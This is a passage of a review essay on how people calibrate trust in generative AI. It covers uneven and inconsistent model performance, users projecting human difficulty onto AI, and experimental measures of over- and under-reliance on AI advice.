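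Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. Training probably explains part of the gap, because developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easier when a computer can recognise success. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) gives this explanation and also reports a result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

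But models can sometimes do well on open-ended tasks. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him money. He writes that the resulting plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had produced it.

Answers can also vary when nothing about the request changes. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave models the same customer feedback and the same question, for example what the top three complaints were. They compared each pair of answers using a measure called churn:

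churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers, and M is the number of themes that match. Churn is 0 if every theme matches and 1 if none does. With 1,000 feedback records, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.765. Two lists of five themes with that churn would share little more than one theme. Churn measures stability rather than correctness, and many complaints may well support several reasonable lists. But a manager who asked only once would see no sign that a second run might have given her different priorities.

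In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in a set. Accuracy had risen a lot over two years of releases, but the models still often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores across tasks.

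Suppose two systems both succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and fails the other four, so its consistency score is 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, and its score is 0.04. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first system, but not the second, because it is equally likely to fail at any task. Low consistency therefore limits how much a user can gain from knowing a model's strengths.

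Rewording a question can also change whether a model gets it right. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions in several equivalent wordings. Average accuracy typically moved by 5 points or less, but the grade changed on up to 23% of questions. Accuracy moved less because gains and losses cancel. If 12 questions in 100 go from right to wrong and 11 go from wrong to right, 23 grades have changed but accuracy has fallen by only one point. The models were older, and the latest from OpenAI was GPT-4.1. Rabanser's team found modest improvement in the newest models they tested, though many were still sensitive to rewording.

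### The jagged frontier

Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) credits the phrase to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who studied consultants using GPT-4. Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and better than those without it on tasks within the model's abilities, but did worse on tasks beyond them.

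The frontier is an error boundary between tasks. It is jagged because similar-looking tasks can fall on opposite sides of it, and because it does not follow what people find hard. Saßmannshausen and Wagener give the example of a model that writes a good poem in Spanish but fails when the poem must have exactly 25 words.

They also describe the frontier as invisible and moving. Nine months after their review, Mollick wrote that the jaggedness of Fable 5.2 no longer consisted of simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts). When he asked it to rebuild a famously hard 1941 literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but it had not detected any of them itself.

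### Functions without labels

Functional specificity was fairly easy to achieve in the pasteurisation plant because the plant was already divided into pumps and a heater. A chat box is a single text field, so its user has to divide her requests into functions herself, and her divisions may not match the differences in the system's reliability.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on clearly defined requests and 60% of the time on open-ended ones. A shop owner asks it about tax and marketing, and half her requests in each subject are clearly defined. She tracks each subject separately and finds that the model is right 75% of the time on both. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes forty, the break-even accuracy is 80%, so she stops using the model for both subjects. Her trust was accurate for the functions she distinguished, tax and marketing, but if she had sorted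 her requests by how clearly defined they were, she would have kept using the model for the defined ones and saved an average of five minutes on each.

Even within a single task, models can be useful for only some parts. In Epoch's October round, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Overall rankings also hide such differences. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch's general index puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A programmer who chose by the general index would get the model that scores lower on software engineering.

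### Models that change

In Lee and See's account, temporal specificity covers faults, repairs and changes in the situation, such as fog. With generative AI, developers also replace the model itself. For example, Epoch's October report covered Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and its November report, three weeks later, covered Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Trust can become too high or too low as a system changes. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. A researcher who had given up on AI charts a few versions earlier would still be making them by hand. She can tell from a new version number that something has changed, but not which tasks the change affects.

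Frequent model replacement also makes fine distinctions harder to learn. Suppose a user gets 60 answers from a model before the next version arrives, and learns whether each one was right. She wants to tell the kinds of task it gets right 90% of the time from those it gets right only 60% of the time. If she distinguishes 5 kinds of task, she sees 12 answers for each, and she might trust the model on a kind if at least 10 were right. She will then wrongly distrust it on a 90% kind 11% of the time and wrongly trust it on a 60% kind 8% of the time. If she distinguishes 20 kinds, she sees only three answers for each. Even if she requires all three to be right, those error rates rise to 27% and 22%.

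So functional and temporal specificity can conflict. A user needs experience with a system to learn which tasks it does well, but an update can make that experience out of date. She can still rely on what she learned from the old version, but then she risks repeating the mistake of the doctor whose updated program began failing on the patients she trusted it with.

### A record made of the easy cases

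Performance information is a record of results, and users can record only the results they can judge. A display shows a pump's flow rate, but judging a research plan requires reading it with about as much care as it takes to write one. Epoch graded the models' work by hand. Using a model as the grader would take less human effort, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

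People tend to check what is easy to check. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,536 messages between 36 undergraduates and ChatGPT over an academic year. The students tested code straight away by running it, but judged conceptual answers by whether they "sounded right".

This habit interacts badly with the way developers train models. If models are strongest where results are easy to check, a user's record will come mostly from their best work. Suppose she runs 100 programs that a model wrote, and 95 of them work. She also uses 100 of its market analyses, of which 60 are sound, but has no way to tell which. Her record shows 95%, while the true figure across both kinds of work is 77.5%. She would overtrust the analyses even if she had never misjudged a result. (The overlap is imperfect, since a computer can check proofs that most users could not follow.)

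### Process and purpose

Lee and See's advice to simplify the algorithm is little help here, because nobody can reduce a large language model to steps that a user could follow. Saßmannshausen and Wagener conclude that people have to learn about these systems by using them. A chatbot will explain its answer on request, but it produces both the answer and the explanation by generating likely text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the answer. Similarly, someone who read only the write-up of GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment would have come away with the wrong explanation for the missing answers.

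Some process information is still sound. A user who knows that a program picks words partly at random will not be surprised when a second run differs from the first. She can also check evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as the code it ran, the settings it chose or the document it cited.

Purpose is even less useful for identifying which tasks a user can trust generative AI with. A cyclist who learns that her route planner was designed for cars has a reason to doubt it, but the makers of a general chatbot intend it for nearly everything. Mollick used the same model for keyboard games, a business plan and a literature course, and he could not have predicted from its purpose which project would need the most correction.

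A product with a narrower purpose can behave more steadily, even on the same model. Bagal and colleagues also tested a system that sorts feedback into fixed categories before anyone asks a question. With Claude Opus 4.8 in both cases, this reduced churn from 0.765 to 0.104. When a theme appeared in two answers, its complaint count was always the same. The categories could still be poor, but a user can examine a fixed list once and then learn how well the system handles each category.

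### Prose as a display

In Lee and See's loop, a chatbot's display is mostly prose, which can be equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which people took fluency and confidence as signs of credibility even when neither reflected accuracy. Trust based on the prose has almost no resolution, because the prose hardly changes when accuracy does.

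One of the students in the ChatGPT study was looking for recent young-adult fiction. The chatbot recommended "Floodlight" by Anna Godbersen, a book that does not exist, and gave a detailed synopsis and a publication date of January 2022. The chatbot had given September 2021 as the end of its knowledge, so the date was a clue that something was wrong, but the style of the answer gave no sign of it. When the student asked where to find the book, the chatbot suggested bookstores and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left. Similarly, the map display used by the officers of the Royal Majesty looked the same whether the positions it showed were right or wrong.

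### Trusting the form and checking the content

Some of the students did trust one part of an answer more than another, often keeping its structure but rejecting its details. Ammari and colleagues call this habit "trust the form, verify the content". It is functional specificity within a single answer. It suits a chat box well because every answer, whatever the subject, has a structure and details that the user can tell apart without labelled functions.

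Ammari's team found this sort of questioning and checking in the messages of only 7 of the 36 students. The true number may be higher, since a student who looked something up in a textbook would leave no trace in the chat. The researchers also didn't measure whether the structures deserved the trust. The students didn't examine the system itself. None asked which version of the model they were using, so they could hardly have adjusted their trust when it changed.

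The rule of trusting the form and verifying the content may be out of date. It suits a chatbot that organises an essay well but invents the references, as the older ChatGPT in these conversations could do. With the newest models, several of the reported failures are in the form. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart for Epoch, and Fable 5.2 planned a dull course for Mollick, whose checks found no major errors of fact. Someone who still follows the rule could now be checking the stronger part of the model's work.

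### Judging each output

Researchers in Lee and See's tradition measure success by whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Karnatak and colleagues object that this measure doesn't distinguish a user who accepts a right answer because she has examined the evidence from one who accepts it because the interface encouraged her to defer. They would instead judge whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, check it, contest it or leave it alone.

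They set three conditions, and strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. The first, epistemic humility, requires the system to signal its limits in a way the user can act on. The second, epistemic access, requires that the user be able to inspect and challenge the basis of the output. A list of citations does not provide this if a lawyer can't tell whether the cited cases support the claim. The third, resistance to epistemic injustice, requires that the system not discount what users and affected communities know from their own experience.

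The grounds for trust matter. If the well-written answers in an experiment are also the correct ones, a participant who simply accepts good writing will look perfectly calibrated, but she will go wrong as soon as she meets a well-written mistake. Researchers can guard against this by including well-written wrong answers in the experiment.

But a user can't judge every output by inspecting it. If she receives 50 a day and spends five minutes on each, inspection will take more than four hours. She has to choose which ones to inspect, and until she inspects them, she can base her trust only on the kind of output and the system's record with that kind. She then uses what she finds to decide whether to accept the output. In the break-even formula, p is the chance that a particular answer is right, so she can estimate it first from the system's record and then raise or lower the estimate after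 inspecting the answer.

Lee and See's account is also less behavioural than the criticism suggests. They separate trust from reliance, and they treat knowledge of how a machine works as one basis for trusting it. Karnatak's team offers principles but no scoring method, so it is hard to test whether systems that meet the three conditions lead people to better decisions.

### Decisions without a right answer

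Benk and Sokol think trust calibration is often a poor fit for the decision people face. In their example, a hiker got a correct answer about which path was shorter and was hurt on that path. They distinguish small-world problems, in which people can list the options and their possible consequences, from large-world problems, in which they can't. In their view, many studies of trust calibration unintentionally reduce a large-world problem to a small-world one that can be scored.

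In a large world, a person could delegate to an AI, but she could instead follow a rule, keep to a routine or proceed by small steps. The conversation with the AI may also change what she wants, and therefore the standard by which she would judge its advice.

One response is to make the theory more exact, as Guo and colleagues did in 2024 with a model of reliance that assumes known payoffs and ideal updating of beliefs. Benk and Sokol reply that such a model works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. The same is true of the break-even formula. For example, a person who doesn't know whether she wants a new career can't say how much she would gain from a right answer.

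A better reply is that large decisions contain small ones. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to retrain as a nurse may get a typical salary, the length of the course and a list of things to consider. The salary and course length have right answers, and she needs to know how far to trust the chatbot on such facts. No single list is correct, but she still has to judge how likely the chatbot is to leave out something that matters to her. Benk and Sokol would like AI to help people work out their goals and options, and the more it does so, the more its users will need to make such judgements.

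People can also measure performance on a task that has no single right answer. Epoch graded charts and research plans against the standard it uses for its staff, and the grades separated better models from worse ones. It could do this because it knew what it wanted from a chart. The would-be nurse may not yet know what she wants from a career, and until she does, nobody can measure how often the chatbot's career advice is right. Benk and Sokol's objection to calibration as a general-purpose standard therefore holds for a question like hers, though they do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

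## Judging an AI by what people find hard

New users of a chatbot don't yet know where it fails, but they know from experience what other people find hard. They know, for example, that someone who can solve an equation can nearly always add two numbers. Many users expect AI to follow the same pattern, so they treat a failure on an easy task as a sign of general weakness and a success on a hard one as a sign of general strength. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection.

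### When difficulty carries over

When judging people, it is reasonable to lose more trust over a mistake on an easy task than over one on a hard task. Suppose a firm hires a bookkeeper who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong bookkeepers get 98% of easy tasks and 70% of hard tasks right, while weak ones get 80% and 20%. If the new bookkeeper gets an easy task wrong, the chance that she is strong falls from 50% to 9%, because weak bookkeepers make such mistakes ten times as often. If she gets a hard task wrong, the chance falls only to 27%, because strong bookkeepers often get those wrong too.

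Suppose the firm buys a program instead. A strong program gets 90% of tasks right and a weak one 60%, however hard people find them. A single error lowers the chance that the program is strong to 20%, whether the task was easy or hard.

| One result | Chance that a bookkeeper is strong | Chance that the program is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 20% |
| Failure on a hard task | 27% | 20% |
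| Success on an easy task | 55% | 60% |
| Success on a hard task | 78% | 60% |

A manager who judged an AI program as she would a bookkeeper would be too harsh when it failed at an easy task and too impressed when it succeeded at a hard one.

Some AI systems resemble the bookkeeper on some kinds of work. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday questions about cause and effect. People averaged 71%, and the models also tended to do worse on the questions that people got wrong more often. For one small model, gemma-4-12b, the correlation with people's accuracy across question types was 0.89. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and found that they did better on the predictions that human experts considered easier. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own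 ratings did.

The evidence on images is mixed. In *When will AI misclassify?*, people correctly predicted which photographs machines would get wrong, and how. For example, a machine might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial. But *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* found consistent differences from human perception even in models that were more accurate than people overall. The two findings are compatible, because a person can see why a machine might mistake the bird for a sundial and still recognise the bird easily. Asking what would confuse the machine may therefore be a better shortcut than asking what would confuse a person.

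Difficulty also depends on what counts as success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) points out that a task may be hard for a model on a single attempt but much easier when the model gets several. A user who sees one failure may therefore be wrong to call the task hard even for that model.

### What people expected of ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether the problems people find hard are also hard for an AI, using a case where human difficulty should be a misleading guide. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem barely helped predict whether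 ChatGPT would solve it.

In December 2023, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. Their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from about 85% to 30%. So people expected difficulty to matter about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person, but it hardly affected ChatGPT's performance.

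The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, so these people's trust was well calibrated on average. They also distinguished between tasks, as functional specificity requires, but they used a feature unrelated to ChatGPT's errors.

Users who wrongly expect ChatGPT to be less accurate on hard problems can do worse than users who expect the same accuracy on all problems. Suppose it gets 82% of both easy and hard problems right, and that a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes thirty. Its answers then save time on average only if more than 75% are right. A user who expects 80% accuracy on every kind of problem accepts all its answers and saves an average of 2.8 minutes on each. A user who expects 90% on easy problems and 65% on hard ones rejects its help with the hard ones and loses that saving on them.

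Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one more problem and revised their estimate for a hard one. As in the bookkeeper's column of the table, a success raised estimates more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Dreyfuss and Raux's results imply that success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, but failure on an easy problem lowered them by only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

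These people had little evidence except their own experience of the problems, and how hard a problem is for people is a reasonable first guess at how hard it is for a machine. The guess does more harm if people keep making it after seeing contrary evidence.

### Giving the machine too much work

A user who projects human difficulty onto an AI may keep doing so despite contrary evidence, because projection affects how she interprets that evidence. Suppose an AI does better than people at hard tasks but worse at easy ones. A user who ranks people and AI on a single scale of ability sees it succeed at the hard tasks, concludes that it must also be better than people at the easy ones, and gives it all the work. If she puts more weight on its failures at the easy tasks, she gives it none. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a user who projects completely never settles on dividing the work, even when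 that would be best.

They tested a version of this in August 2024. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. For each one, they chose either a random person or an AI to solve it and saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants assigned ten problems of each kind. The best plan was to give people the easier problems and the AI the harder ones, for an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20. Giving the AI everything would average 13.2, and giving people everything would average 10.1.

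For 59 participants, the AI was a humanlike assistant called Morgan, and for 58 it was a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73%. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that human features encourage projection and so can lead people to give an AI work it does badly.

Even in the Morgan group, most people learned to divide the work, so at most a minority projected completely. The benefit of the plainer presentation is also uncertain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants shown the black box were again less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had misjudged which problems people found harder, so they added the school levels to the second version to make the difficulty clear.

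Projection can also make a more capable machine less useful. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of two models that are always right at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second handle multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if she asks about each equally often, a third of her answers will be wrong.

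Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by collecting 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. When the questions were paired at random, most people didn't change their estimate. A statistical model fitted to the judgements estimated a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would rarely affect expectations about advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer would do so more often.

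Vafa and colleagues then used the fitted model to estimate how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 scored best with a break-even accuracy of 50%, at 0.569 out of 1, but worst with a break-even accuracy of 99%, at 0.379. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers, and they doubted GPT-4's slightly less than those of weaker models. The reversal was small, since the best model at that level scored only 0.392. The clearer result is that people's expectations were a poor guide to errors for all eight models when one mistake outweighed many correct answers.

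### Strange mistakes and borrowed tastes

People expect a machine to find the same tasks hard that they do, and to misunderstand in the ways a person would. They may lose more trust when it misunderstands in some other way.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a set that people have checked, so when it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or compare brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

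In the summer of 2024, 905 current or expecting parents read five real conversations with Dewey. The first three answers were helpful and the last two were not. For 451 parents, the two failures were mistakes a person might plausibly make. The other 454 saw stranger failures, which a separate group of parents had rated as equally useless. The strange failures lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the plausible ones did, and trust by 75% more.

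The parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of articles. Of those who had seen strange failures, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15 people) used it. Because these numbers are so small, the difference in links chosen is much firmer evidence than the difference in use.

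Some of the parents may have guessed that rewording a question would fix a near miss more easily than a bizarre answer. That would be a sensible reason to choose the articles after a bizarre answer, but it would not explain why estimates of Dewey's overall accuracy also fell so much further after one. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and most of its answers were very useful.

People also project their tastes onto AI, which matters when they let it make choices that have no single right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people in January 2025 to make nine economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. When deciding how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, people gave 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In a gambling problem, people bet 32 tokens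 and predicted that GPT-4o would bet more, at 36, but it bet less, at 12. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Participants also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave the stranger ten tokens more than average typically predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more than others predicted. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted better. In September 2025 they asked another 300 people to predict other people's choices instead. These participants projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

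GPT-4o made each choice without writing out any reasoning, and newer models may choose differently, so the gap between AI's choices and people's could shrink. But if two people with different tastes each expect the same AI to share theirs, at least one of them will be wrong, however well the AI reflects the average person.

### Do failures on easy tasks cost more trust?

If people judge machines by human standards, a machine's failure on an easy task should reduce their trust more than a failure on a hard one. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found this in two experiments in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. In both experiments, people who had seen failures on easy trials trusted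 the aid less on difficult trials and disagreed with it more, and they performed worse as a result. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues likewise found that a classification program seemed less accurate when its mistakes were on items described as easy.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same from generative AI. In a preregistered experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with forks. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price if they had bid at least as much. Under this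 rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, which is 30 cents for someone who thinks the tool will succeed 60% of the time.

Seeing more errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 at an error rate of 10% to $0.24 at 30% and $0.21 at 50%. But the average bid did not differ significantly between people who had seen failures on easy diagrams ($0.23) and those who had seen failures on hard ones ($0.25; p = 0.161).

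To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment from clarity. A tool's pattern of errors is aligned if it matches what the user expected, and clear if the user is certain where the tool succeeds and fails. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it does superhuman arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it readily because they know what it can do. Alignment helps users reach clarity sooner because they need fewer examples to see a pattern they already expect. In the diagram experiment, failures on simple diagrams were unexpected but just as easy to spot as failures on complex ones. If clarity is what matters for reliance, the two kinds of failure should have had similar effects.

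That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary clarity, and other differences between the studies could also account for the results. One is how easily people notice the errors. Someone searching for targets may notice when the aid misses an obvious one but not when it misses a faint one. Failures on easy targets would then reduce trust more partly because people see more of them. The diagram experiment removed this difference by showing participants every result and then a summary.

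Averaging the bids may also have hidden what people learned. Suppose one participant learns that the tool fails on simple diagrams, and bids 10 cents on those and 40 cents on complex ones, while another learns the opposite and reverses the bids. With equal numbers of simple and complex diagrams, both average 25 cents. The test had two easier diagrams, two harder ones and four in between, so people who had learned the pattern perfectly could have produced the same averages as people who had ignored it. Madhavan's team looked at difficult trials separately, where a general loss of trust would show.

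The studies may not disagree much. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a failure on an easy task lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, that difference would be worth about 2.5 cents in a bid. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 5 cents, and their result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 3 cents, roughly how much bids fell when people saw two more errors.

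Two of their other results suggest that difficulty still matters somewhat. In surveys before and after the task, easy failures lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be significantly more than hard ones did. And among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy failures bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming, but it might help explain the difference from 2006, because people who have heard a lot about AI may already expect it to make mistakes that a person would not.

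Anthis and colleagues propose testing clarity directly, for example by making the tool fail at random or whenever a label contains an unusual character. They expect such hidden patterns to reduce reliance more than failures on easy tasks do. In Bansal's earlier assembly-line game, random errors made the error boundary harder for players to learn.

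## Over-reliance and under-reliance on generative AI

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer may have been persuaded by it or may already have agreed. To tell these apart, researchers ask people to answer a question alone, show them the machine's advice, and then let them answer again. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) took this design from research on human advisers and used it to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

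### Counting the two errors

If a person's first answer matches the machine's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases in which one was right and the other wrong. People over-rely when they give up a right answer for the machine's wrong one, and under-rely when they keep a wrong answer after the machine gives the right one.

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / all cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

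under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

(Schemmer and colleagues report the opposite shares, so in their paper higher is better.)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. Alone, each would get 60 right, and the AI would get 80 right. Each person's initial answer matches the AI's on 60 questions. On the other 40, the AI is right 30 times and the person 10 times.

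| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 30) | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 10) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Under-reliance rate | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Over-reliance rate | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Final answers that are right | 80 | 70 | 60 |

All three agree with the AI 80% of the time, which is also how often the AI is right, so they would look perfectly calibrated in a study that recorded only agreement. Yet Cleo gets no more answers right than she would have alone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It is 50% for all three, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

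A questionnaire can miss the difference too, because all three might say they trust the AI to be right 80% of the time. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. Highlighting the words the advice was based on cut under-reliance from 70% to 61%, but trust ratings barely differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them.

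We also have to read the two rates together. Without highlights, people in the hotel experiment followed wrong advice only 28% of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But they followed right advice only 30% of the time, so they were mostly keeping their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. That was reasonable, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

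This design makes people think before they see the advice, whereas chatbot users often ask first. Over-reliance may therefore be more common in everyday use than these experiments suggest.

### Advice without feedback

People can't adjust to an adviser's record if they never find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments, the first with 123 psychology students. Participants answered two-option questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth measured how far participants would still follow its advice.

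When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the model's record made no reliable difference. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

These figures show whether trust followed the model's record, and without feedback it did not. They are not the two error rates, because the fifth piece of advice could be right or wrong regardless of the earlier advice.

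The questions were unusually hard to judge, though. In an earlier test, people got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People who ask about their own field can partly check the answers against what they already know. Jones and colleagues found slight evidence of this, as advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it, but only when participants were very confident at the start.

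### Physicians and a model that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance among people who knew the subject. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answers with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

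In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these, an over-reliance rate of 35%. In another 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and the model was right. The physician failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of these, an under-reliance rate of 36%. Unlike the people judging hotel reviews, the physicians distinguished good advice from bad.

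Before answering again, physicians judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. They gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source did, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. A supporting source was a useful clue, because the model was right more often when it had one. However, physicians already inclined to accept the answer may have read the sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

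The model was Llama-4 Scout, which is well behind the leading models of late 2026. A better model would give physicians fewer wrong answers to resist, though its mistakes might be harder to spot.

### Using AI when it saves no time

A person can also over-rely on an AI whose answer is right, if getting the answer takes more time than it saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with GPT-4o and a total of 2,691 people. The tasks were small, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message, and each had an easier and a harder version.

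One group said which tasks they would rather do with AI, and chose AI for 33% of them. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. The gap was wider on the easier versions, where the first group chose AI for 20% and the second used it for 38%.

People also expected too much from it. They predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They were about right on how long they would take without AI, but thought that a task with AI would take 43 seconds when it took 86. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average. On the easier versions, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than people without it.

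A user who overestimates the time a right answer saves will underestimate how accurate a tool must be to save her time overall. Suppose a wrong answer wastes five minutes. If she believes that a right one saves 55.7 seconds, she puts the break-even accuracy at 84%, but if it really saves 7.5 seconds, the break-even accuracy is 98%. With a tool that she knows is right 90% of the time, she expects to gain about 20 seconds per task but loses about 23.

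Trying the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. In the third experiment, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Those who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

People gave fewer wrong or careless answers with AI, but the comparison leaves this benefit out. Such answers made up 4.7% of the unaided answers and 2.3% of the AI-assisted ones, and Yu and colleagues removed them before measuring time. Some people also used the chatbot just to check their work, which is sensible if an error matters. None of the tasks took more than five minutes by hand, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that take hours.

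### Better scores, but the same overconfidence

People may also misjudge how well they have done with an AI's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in which people answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and then guessed how many they had got right. In the first, 246 people using ChatGPT with GPT-4o averaged 13.0 correct answers but guessed 16.5. The second, with 452 people, promised a bonus for accurate guesses and added a group without AI.

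| Second experiment | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

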